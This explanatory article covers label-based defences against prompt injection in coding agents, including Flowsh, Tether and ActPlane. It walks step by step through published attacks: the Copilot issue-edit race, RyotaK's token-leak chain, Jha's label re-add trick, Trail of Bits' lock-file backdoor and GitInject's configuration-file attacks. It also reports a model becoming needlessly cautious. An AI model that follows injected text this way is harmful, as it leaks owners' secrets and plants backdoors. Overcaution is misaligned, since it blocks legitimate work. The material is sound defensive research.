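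Labels can reduce the number of prompts. Suppose Ben's agent answers ten issues on the Pacman project. If the software requires approval for every comment, Ben gets ten prompts. Under robust declassification he gets none, because the agent has read nothing private. If the agent opens a payroll file after the fifth issue, Ben gets a prompt for each of the remaining five comments, even if none of them mentions payroll. Label creep can therefore bring back the prompt fatigue that labels are meant to reduce.

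Labels can also make approval prompts more specific. An ordinary prompt shows the tool and its arguments, so the user has to notice that a long comment contains something private. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted data came from, or which data the agent is about to share and with whom. In GitLost, a prompt could have warned that the comment would be public and that the agent had read both a stranger's issue and a private repository called `testlocal`. Prompts should also use names, because few users would recognize the account IDs that Microsoft's sample policy uses to list the extra readers.

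The context label records what the agent has read, whether or not the agent used it. Even with a specific prompt, the user still has to read the comment to see whether it reveals anything.

The GitLost workflow also ran unattended, so nobody could answer a prompt. The software can then deny the call or hold it for later. MCP Directory recommends reviewing public posts before they go out if outsiders can reach the workflow. Safe outputs suits this well because the proposed comment is already in a file, and a maintainer could approve it before the separate job posts it.

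## Shell commands, cloned repositories and local files

A tool server can label its results in `_meta`, but a coding agent can also get the same content through its shell. If Ben's agent requests a Pacman source file from the GitHub MCP server, the result carries the label "untrusted, public". If the agent runs `git clone` and opens the file on Ben's computer, it gets the same text with no label. Downloaded packages, test output and logs searched with `grep` also reach the agent as unlabelled text.

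Software can't work out the missing label by reading the command. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out in *Tether* (2026) that a command may start a Python script that makes its own network requests, but the command line shows only the script's name. `curl URL | bash` downloads a program and runs it, so its effects depend on what the website sends. Building a cloned project also runs code that its contributors wrote.

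Microsoft notes that label tracking also applies to shell and file tools, but its announcement covers only MCP tools. In one mode of GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can use the `gh` command instead of an MCP server, and GitHub applies the integrity floor to both. This does not cover packages that other programs download.

Without better information, the agent's software can treat all shell output as untrusted and private and require approval for every command. This is safe, but a coding agent uses the shell so often that it would constantly need approval.

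### How Flowsh follows a command

Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, a Linux shell for agents that observes what a command does instead of trying to predict it. Each command gets its own label, separate from the context label, because a program can read a file that the model never sees. Flowsh handles a command as follows:

1. It starts the command in a sandbox, where the command can reach files and the network only through channels that Flowsh monitors. The command's label starts as the agent's context label.
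2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel notes every file the command opens. Flowsh joins each file's label to the command's label.
3. All network traffic goes through a proxy. When the command connects to a website, Flowsh joins the website's label before any data comes back.
4. Before forwarding a request, the proxy checks whether the policy lets data with the command's current label go to that destination.
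5. File changes go into a temporary layer, leaving the real files untouched. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks the changes and either applies them or requests approval.
6. Flowsh puts the final label on the changed files and on the command's output. If the model sees the output, the agent's software joins that label to the context label.

The command's label is therefore:

context ⊔ inserted variables ⊔ files opened ⊔ websites contacted

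Flowsh can wait until a command finishes to check its file changes because it can still discard them, but it can't undo a network request. The proxy checks even requests that only fetch a page, since the address can contain stolen text. If it blocks a request, the command continues without a response and Flowsh returns an approval ID. The agent can include that ID when it runs the command again, and the user then decides whether to allow the request before the command starts. An approval covers one destination and one label, for that command only.

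The user accepts or rejects all of a command's file changes together. Accepting only some changes could break a project, for example by renaming a file but not updating the configuration that points to it.

The monitor counts an opened file as fully read, even if the program did not use its contents. It stores its records in a buffer and pauses the command when the buffer is three-quarters full. If a record is still lost, Flowsh treats the command as one that may have read any file and applies the strictest label.

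### Labels that stay with files

Flowsh stores each label in the file's extended attributes, which Linux uses to hold extra information about a file. The label remains across agent sessions and computer restarts, and it applies whichever path the agent uses to reach the file. A command inside the sandbox can't change these labels, though the user's own programs can. Because a filename can carry information too, Flowsh keeps a separate label for the names in each folder.

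Stored labels let an agent keep track of private data after copying it. Sistla and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, illustrate this with three commands. The first uploads a harmless report to a website. The second copies a sensitive list of servers over the report, and the third repeats the upload. The first and third commands are identical, but their system, Tether, allows the first and blocks the third because the report now has the list's label.

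Files that existed before the agent starts need initial labels. Flowsh applies a default label to any file without a stored one, and its developers set this default to untrusted and readable only by the user. This is the strictest label in their scheme, so a file that loses its label becomes harder to use but no easier to leak. They gave project folders more lenient labels. For a task on a private research project, for instance, they labelled the documents as trusted and readable by the user and the research team.

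Tether labels files by matching patterns in their paths. A rule can mark a single file as sensitive, or mark every file whose path ends in `/id_rsa`, a common name for a private key, as secret. If several rules match a file, Tether joins their labels. In the upload example, every file without a rule is public, which is convenient but leaves a private file unprotected if someone forgets to write a rule for it.

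A strict default label needs exceptions for the computer's own programs and settings. Flowsh's monitor also counts the files that a command executes, so if those had the default label, running `git` would make the command untrusted and private.

### Cloning, reading and building

Suppose Ben asks his agent to adapt Pacman's timeout code to a design in a private payroll file on his computer. He has labelled the file trusted and readable by Ana, Ben and Chloe. Websites are untrusted and public, while package registries and the computer's own programs are trusted and public.

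The policy allows a network request if the command's label is trusted or public, a rule called robust declassification. Untrusted commands may change files in the project folder, except protected ones such as Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). The model sees the output of every command.

| Step | Label afterwards | Is Ben asked? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben makes his request | Trusted, public | No |
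| The agent clones Pacman | Untrusted, public | No, because the request contains nothing private and the new files stay in the project folder |
| The agent prints the design file | Untrusted, readable by Ana, Ben and Chloe | No, because nothing leaves the computer |
| The agent runs Pacman's build, which requests a package | Untrusted, readable by Ana, Ben and Chloe | Not yet: the proxy blocks the request and Flowsh returns an approval ID |
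| The agent runs the build again with the approval ID | Untrusted, readable by Ana, Ben and Chloe | Yes, before the build starts |

If Ben approves, the build downloads the package and writes its results to the project folder without prompting him again. Those files get the last label in the table, so an agent that opens one next week will have the same restrictions. If the build also tried to install a Git hook, Ben would get a second prompt when the build finished.

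The blocked request probably contained only a package name. But strangers contributed to the build script, and text from Pacman could also have led the agent to put part of the design into the command. Flowsh can't tell whether this happened.

The order of the steps matters. If the agent had built Pacman before opening the design file, the command's label would have been public and Ben would not have been asked. But if the build script itself had opened the design file, the proxy would have blocked requests from then on, even though the design had never entered the model's context.

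### Fewer approvals, with some loss of work

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with 89 shell tasks, and on 17 knowledge-work tasks of their own. The knowledge-work tasks included sorting GitHub issues, planning a week from a calendar and comparing published research with a private project. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and attempted each task three times.

They compared Flowsh with four alternatives:

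- The lax sandbox allows everything.
- The standard sandbox protects critical files and allows only commonly used websites.
- The strict sandbox blocks all file writes and every website except package registries.
- Basic label tracking treats all shell output as untrusted and private.

In the first round, a simulated approver rejected every action that an attack had influenced and accepted everything else. The lax and standard sandboxes required approval for every shell command because neither can guarantee that a command is safe. The table shows results without attacks.

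| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Basic label tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh reduced approvals by a factor of 5.8 on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, but completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. Much of the reduction on Terminal-Bench occurred because the testers labelled its files trusted and public, so few commands could break the policy. On the knowledge tasks, basic label tracking needed only 1.8 approvals, and Flowsh's main advantage over it was that the agent finished many more tasks.

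The 19 attack cases placed hostile text in sources such as emails, issues and web pages. Eleven tried to overwrite a file that runs code later, and eight tried to send out private data. As a worst case, the testers gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the model had read the text. In the second round, nobody could approve anything, and Flowsh and basic label tracking blocked whatever they couldn't guarantee to be safe.

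| Defence | Successful attacks | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Basic label tracking | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The attack totals differ because they exclude runs in which the hostile text never reached a model. No attack succeeded against Flowsh in the first round either, but the simulated approver guaranteed that result for every defence. In that round, Flowsh's first approval request was for the attack itself in 39 of 45 runs, so a real user would have had few harmless requests to approve before it.

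The zero in the second round is good evidence that the monitor and proxy didn't miss a route in these tests. It is weaker evidence about everyday use, because the testers chose the file labels for each task and every attack aimed at something the policy was meant to protect.

Most of the lost work was in tasks that combined untrusted and private data. The agent completed 21 of 27 such runs with the approver, using about 2.5 approvals per run, but only 6 without it. It completed all 24 of the other knowledge runs in both rounds. An unattended agent will therefore often fail to finish tasks that combine untrusted text with private files.

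Labels visible to a model can make it too cautious. None of the six failures with the approver came from Flowsh blocking an action. In some, the model decided not to open a link in an untrusted issue, and in others it cut off network access for software it had downloaded.

Shell commands also ran more slowly in Flowsh, taking 0.4 to 1 second compared with less than 0.1 second in the lax sandbox. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because the model received extra instructions about labels.

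### What Flowsh can't track

Flowsh ends every process when the command that started it ends, so an agent can't start a test server with one command and query it with the next, which is a normal way to test a web application. This limitation caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs in the first round. The proxy also can't handle some kinds of network traffic, including HTTP/3.

A single label for each command is imprecise. If a script writes a public summary and then opens a private file, Flowsh labels the summary private, because it labels file changes only at the end and ignores the order of events. Kim and colleagues think recording the order could avoid some of these mistakes. They haven't tested whether Flowsh's more specific prompts help people make better decisions.

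For repository content, the most serious limitation is that Flowsh gives each website one label. GitHub hosts both public and private repositories, but clones of both get the same network label. In the tests, that label was "untrusted, public" for every site except package registries, so a cloned private repository could count as public unless the command also opened a private file, such as one containing a password. Labelling all of GitHub private would prevent this, but clones of public repositories would then be labelled private too.

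Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the label based on which data the request's access token can open, or getting more precise labels from the website. They also provide a software library that lets an agent's other tools store labels on files. With it, an agent's software could clone a repository, look up its visibility and label the new files to match.

### ActPlane and other operating-system approaches

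*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also enforces rules in the Linux kernel, but a model writes them. The model turns an instruction such as "data read from `.env` must not reach the network" into a short formal rule. A program that opens `.env` gets a label, which spreads to the programs it starts and the files it writes. If a labelled program tries to connect to an outside website, the kernel blocks the connection.

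Rules define what ActPlane's labels mean, so the labels can also enforce an instruction such as "run the tests before committing". Rules loaded before the agent starts are fixed, and the agent can add restrictions but not remove them. ActPlane can block an action, stop the program or send the agent a warning. Unlike Flowsh, it doesn't hold file changes for a user to approve. Kim and colleagues note that the ActPlane paper doesn't explain how file labels survive a restart.

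Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules on 190 recorded agent sessions, including some where the forbidden action was hidden inside a script. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of sessions, compared with 48.9% for FIDES, which tracks labels only at the level of tool calls. When the forbidden action was well hidden, FIDES almost never led to the right outcome.

Much of the difference came from ActPlane's explanations. Without them, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations (75.4% instead of 77.2%), but the share of right outcomes fell to 53.7% because agents often lacked the information they needed to correct themselves.

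In a separate test on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. It slowed recorded agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. Both slowdown measurements used fixed workloads that broke no rules, whereas Flowsh's came from live agents, so the two systems' figures aren't directly comparable.

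Tether is closer to Flowsh because it runs each command in a temporary layer, then applies or discards the changes. It blocked all 344 attacks in its main test and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless sessions. The test excluded sessions with background processes or other activity that Tether couldn't trace. The researchers refined the policy using sessions from the same benchmarks, so the false-alarm rate may be higher elsewhere. Some false alarms came from searching the whole disk with `grep`, which opens secret files even if the agent needs nothing from them.

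These systems also differ in how soon a private file restricts the agent. Tether can copy a file's label to another file without changing the agent's context label, because the model hasn't seen the contents. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), is less precise. Once the agent receives output from a program that opened a sensitive file, every later command in the session carries the mark and can send data only to destinations that follow from the user's request.

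## Attacks that labels let through

An attack can succeed even when the software tracks every file and command correctly and tool servers label their content honestly. A label can be too lenient because a trusted person approved or passed on hostile text, or the label can be right but the policy permits the harmful action.

### A trusted source turns hostile

If an attacker takes over the account of Ana, a Pacman maintainer, GitHub Agentic Workflows still treats comments posted from it as "approved". GitHub relies on the network firewall, the agent's sandbox and safe outputs to limit the damage. The GitHub MCP server would label the same comments untrusted. But if Ana can also push to the private payroll repository, the attacker can put the same text in a file there, and the server will label it "trusted, private".

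An attacker with push access can also change code without an agent's help. GitHub (2026) describes recent attacks that used stolen credentials to add malicious workflows, which then stole more credentials. In July, GitHub began holding suspicious workflow runs on public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them in a signed-in web session, so a stolen access token alone isn't enough to approve a run. An agent is most useful to the attacker when it can access things the stolen account can't, such as another team's private code.

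A maintainer can also merge hostile text by mistake. The commit then gets the highest level, "merged", and passes every floor. Deleting the text later doesn't fully undo this, because the old commit stays in the main branch's history and keeps its level. Blocking the author should hide the commit, but it would also hide everything else that person wrote.

The remaining defences against both attacks limit what the agent can do. A token with narrow permissions restricts what the agent can read and change, and a reviewer can still reject its pull request.

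### Text edited after approval

In May 2025, GitHub released a Copilot agent that starts work when a maintainer assigns it an issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, found that an attacker could change the issue between the assignment and the moment the agent read it. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker opened a reasonable feature request on a public repository.
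2. A maintainer read the request and assigned it to Copilot.
3. Within seconds, the attacker edited the issue. Once Copilot had read the new text, the attacker restored the original and deleted the edited version from the issue's history.
4. Copilot followed the edited text and added a workflow to a new branch of the repository.
5. The attacker opened a pull request against that branch. This started the workflow, which gave the attacker the repository's secrets and a token that could change its code.

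GitHub already required approval for workflow runs that Copilot triggered, but anyone else could trigger the workflows it wrote. GitHub closed that route within days of the report and fixed the timing flaw in July 2025. Khan had also reported a second vulnerability, still undisclosed, which remained exploitable that December.

Agentic Workflows appears to have a similar gap. According to the gateway's documentation on pkg.go.dev, an approval label raises an item to "approved". Neither that documentation nor GitHub's guide to the filter describes a check for later edits. Suppose a maintainer approves Gwen's issue on Pacman and Gwen then rewrites it. If the filter works as documented, the new text is "approved" too. Gwen doesn't have to act within seconds, because the approval lasts as long as the label does.

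An attacker can also edit a trusted person's text. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, showed how to combine two workflows that ran Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub:

1. Anyone could start the first workflow by opening an issue. The attacker's issue led the agent to reveal its GitHub token in a public summary of the run.
2. The token could edit issues but not code. The attacker waited for someone with write access to ask Claude for help in an issue, then edited that issue before the second workflow fetched it.
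3. The second agent leaked credentials that the attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the code.

The edited issue would be rated "approved" on the five-level scale because its author has write access. Claude's own permission check passed for the same reason. A narrow token gave little protection because permission to edit issues was enough to reach an agent with stronger credentials.

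The weakness that exposed the first token was in Anthropic's example workflow, so many projects had copied it. RyotaK reports that attackers exploited variants before the article appeared. Anthropic's software now ignores issues and comments edited after the event that starts the run.

This cut-off works only if the software uses the right time. In August 2026, Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* described a way to move it. A maintainer starts the agent at 10:01 by adding an issue label. Someone with only the triage role posts a comment at 10:02, then removes the label and adds it again at 10:03. The software set the cut-off to the most recent time anyone had added that label, which was now 10:03, so it included the comment.

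The comment in Jha's test was a single value with no instructions. The maintainer had asked the agent to copy the latest such value into a file, so the agent committed and pushed the attacker's value. A model that ignored every injected instruction would have done the same. The test used local repositories and simulated GitHub responses. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and Jha had no confirmed fix by 24 August.

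### Tying approval to a fixed revision

A maintainer who approves an issue has judged the text it contained at that moment. If the approval is tied to the issue's number or author, it also covers text the maintainer has never seen.

Developers had this problem before coding agents. In January 2025, GitHub Security Lab reported it in a GitHub tool that lets maintainers deploy a pull request by posting a comment. An attacker could change the code after approval but before deployment. In the documentation for its code scanner, CodeQL, GitHub advises fetching approved code by commit identifier instead of branch name. A commit identifier always refers to the same code, even if someone later changes the branch.

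Software could do the same for issues by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, when a maintainer approves it:

- level = max(base, approved), if the current text has the stored hash
- level = base, otherwise

Gwen's rewritten issue would then fall back to "none". Honest corrections would also cancel the approval, so a maintainer would have to review the issue again after even a typo fix.

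Current systems provide only part of this protection:

| System | What the approval covers | What happens after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Merged commits in Agentic Workflows | One fixed commit | The edit creates a new commit with its own level |
| Approval labels and reactions in Agentic Workflows | The whole issue, pull request or comment | The new text appears to keep the approval |
| Anthropic's agent on GitHub | Text from before the run's starting event | The software ignores later edits, but Jha's method moved the cut-off |
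| GitHub's Copilot agent | The issue that a maintainer assigned | GitHub has fixed the timing flaw, but Khan doesn't explain how |

Approving a fixed revision of an issue helps only if the maintainer has seen all of it. GitHub's web page doesn't display some parts of an issue, such as the full address behind a link, so the approval screen should show the text exactly as the agent will receive it. The revision's hash also doesn't cover the content of linked web pages, which their owners can change at any time.

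### Outside text in private repositories

Private repositories contain a lot of text that their collaborators didn't write. Developers copy in other people's packages, save customers' logs as test data and import support tickets. The GitHub MCP server labels this text by how the agent reads it, following the rules on pkg.go.dev. The last column applies robust declassification to a public post by an agent that has read nothing else:

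| Outside text | How the agent reads it | Label | Public post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied package | Committed file | Trusted, private | Allow |
| Customer's log saved as test data | Committed file | Trusted, private | Allow |
| Customer's log pasted into an issue | Issue | Untrusted, private | Block |
| Build log | Workflow tool | Untrusted, private | Block |
| Imported support ticket | Issue | Untrusted, private | Block |
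| Support tickets exported to a file | Committed file | Trusted, private | Allow |

Suppose an attacker publishes a package with hostile text in its documentation, and Chloe copies the package into payroll. Ben later asks an agent to fix a payroll bug and report a related problem on Pacman. The agent reads the package's documentation, which leads it to open a salary file and paste the contents into the public report. The software calculates the context label from Ben's request, the package and the salary file:

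(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (trusted, private)

Robust declassification allows the post. If the package had the label it deserves, the result would be different:

(trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, private) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

The same policy would now block the post. One wrong integrity label therefore removes the protection that would have stopped GitLost. The integrity policy fails in the same way and would also let the agent make harmful changes to payroll's code.

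The five-level scale doesn't help either, since everything in a private repository is at least "approved". Setting the minimum trust level to "merged" would remove pasted logs and imported tickets but keep the copied package.

The confidentiality policy would stop the leak because it applies regardless of the integrity label, though it would also block releases that Ben intends. A token without write access to public repositories would also stop the leak, but a network sandbox that allows access to GitHub would not.

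A project could also mark its folders of copied packages as untrusted. This would correct the label but cause more label creep whenever the agent opens one of those files.

### A backdoor in a public pull request

Some attacks release no private data at all. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes a 2025 demonstration against GitHub's Copilot agent, using a small web application that the security company had written itself:

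1. The attacker opened a public issue asking for Spanish and French translations. The issue also contained text that GitHub's web page didn't display.
2. A maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot.
3. Copilot added the translations. The hidden text also led it to download and run a script.
4. The script changed a package's address in the project's lock file, which lists the exact packages to install.
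5. Copilot opened a pull request containing both changes. Once the maintainer had merged and deployed it, the altered package let the attacker run commands on the server.

Copilot's firewall allowed the download because the script was on GitHub. The demonstration shows the attack can work but gives no success rate.

The issue's label is "untrusted, public", and so is the agent's context after reading it. An honest request for the same translations would have the same label, so no policy can tell the two apart:

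| Issue | Confidentiality policy | Robust declassification | Integrity policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest request for translations | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Request with hidden instructions | Allow | Allow | Block |

The confidentiality policy allows the pull request because it contains only public text. The integrity policy blocks the backdoor if the project treats pull requests as consequential, but it also blocks the legitimate fix. A maintainer could endorse the legitimate issue to let the fix through, but in the demonstration the two issues looked the same on the page, and the maintainer would have endorsed either.

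Review is the main remaining defence. GitHub lets its Copilot agent push to only one branch and requires a person to merge the result. The person who asked for the change can't also give the required approval. GitHub also checks new dependencies against a database of known malware and vulnerabilities, but that check could miss this backdoor, which gave a legitimate package a different address.

Trail of Bits chose the lock file because programmers rarely review changes to it. An automated test that rejects packages from outside the official registry would probably catch this backdoor, but an attacker could put the next one in ordinary code.

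### Attacks on agents in build pipelines

Many projects run coding agents in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and release software. A pipeline may start an agent on every outside pull request without anyone's approval. According to Microsoft (2026), the machine that runs the job may hold cloud credentials and package publishing tokens as well as a GitHub token.

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tested attacks on such agents. For each run, their software created a temporary GitHub repository, installed a real workflow and submitted hostile content through a pull request or an issue. It then checked the outcome and deleted the repository. The researchers tried 11 kinds of attack on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They repeated each test five times and counted an attack as successful against a workflow if it worked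 on at least one of the models they tried. By that count, 15 of 23 combinations succeeded:

| Attacker's goal | Successful combinations |
|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 5 of 10 |
| Make an AI reviewer miss a flaw | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's AI bill | 4 of 4 |

The most serious attacks used configuration files, which hold a project's standing instructions for agents. The attacker added such a file to a pull request. The workflow downloaded the proposed changes, and the agent's software loaded the file as if it came from the project's owner. Seven of the nine models followed at least one of these attacks, but six of the nine resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, not counting attempts to run up the bill.

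These attacks show where a label could go missing, though Isbarov and colleagues didn't test labels. A file in a stranger's unmerged pull request should be labelled "untrusted, public". If the software loads the file as part of its standing instructions, which it treats as trusted, the context starts out trusted and the integrity policy allows the actions that follow. To prevent this, the software would have to label the file by the branch it came from or load configuration only from the main branch.

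A correct label wouldn't stop a pull request from misleading an automated reviewer. In one test, a pull request added flawed security code and a configuration file that steered Claude away from the flaw. Claude reported the flaw only when the file was absent. The review contained only public text, so the confidentiality policy would allow it. The integrity policy could block it only by blocking every automated review of outsiders' code.

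The researchers also measured several countermeasures against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary review tasks:

| Countermeasure | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token in the downloaded files | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
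| Remove Markdown files, including configuration files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Keeping the token out of the downloaded files takes one line of configuration and had no downside in these tests. The author filter stopped every attack because they all came from outsiders, and it excludes all outsiders' work from review. It wouldn't stop a hostile configuration file that a maintainer had already merged. Removing the agent's permission to merge prevented automatic merging, but all nine attacks still reached their original goals.

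The samples are small, so an attack that failed in all five attempts could still work up to 43% of the time. The providers may also have changed their software since the researchers reported the flaws. But the attacks weren't limited to one platform. Two that used configuration files also worked in all five runs on both GitLab and Hugging Face.

The study also shows that simulated tests can miss attacks that work in practice. The researchers adapted AgentDojo, the benchmark used to evaluate FIDES, for build pipelines. The adapted version wrongly predicted that 10 of 14 successful attacks would fail, mainly because its simulated shell lacked the credentials found on a real build machine. FIDES's results on AgentDojo therefore provide little evidence about attacks that depend on details of the real environment.

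### Leaks through the agent's choices

Untrusted text can cause harm just by increasing how much work an agent does. In the billing attack, a long pull request led the agent to produce a long response. Isbarov and colleagues measured a cost of $1.11 per pull request when Claude complied and $0.32 when it refused, so a hundred would cost the owner between $32 and $111. The text is public and the agent releases nothing private, so a label check would not block the attack. Spending caps and input size limits are better suited to this problem.

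An agent's choices can also start other agents. If a stranger's issue leads a triage agent to assign the issue, the assignment may start a workflow with more access. GitHub can hold an agent's low-confidence changes to issues until someone approves them, but calls this "a workflow convenience, not a security control" (GitHub, 2026). An agent with permission to change issues can skip the approval and make the change directly.

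What an agent does or doesn't do can also reveal private information. If Gwen's issue leads Ben's agent to search payroll for a company's name, a match blocks the agent's reply on Pacman, but an empty result doesn't. Gwen can then tell whether the name is in payroll by seeing whether the agent replies.

She can repeat this with more issues. If each of n issues has k outcomes that she can tell apart, she learns at most

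n × log₂ k bits

If each issue either gets a reply or doesn't, ten issues reveal at most 10 bits, enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024. That could identify a customer on a list of a thousand companies. A random 128-bit key would take at least 128 issues, which a maintainer would be more likely to notice. If Gwen can also tell a quick reply from a slow one, each issue has three possible outcomes, and ten issues can distinguish 59,049 possibilities.

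The server could prevent the leak from empty results by labelling a search according to all the repositories it covers, not just those with matches. The context would then become private whether or not payroll contained the name, and the software would block the reply in both cases. Flume applies the same principle by requiring a program to change its label before receiving a message. The drawback is that one broad search would stop the agent from answering strangers for the rest of the session, even if it found only public issues.

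Timing is harder to hide. Anyone can see how long a workflow on a public repository takes to run, and a search with many matches may make the run longer. A project could delay every run to a fixed length, but replies would be slower. A token limited to Pacman would close both channels, because the agent couldn't search payroll.
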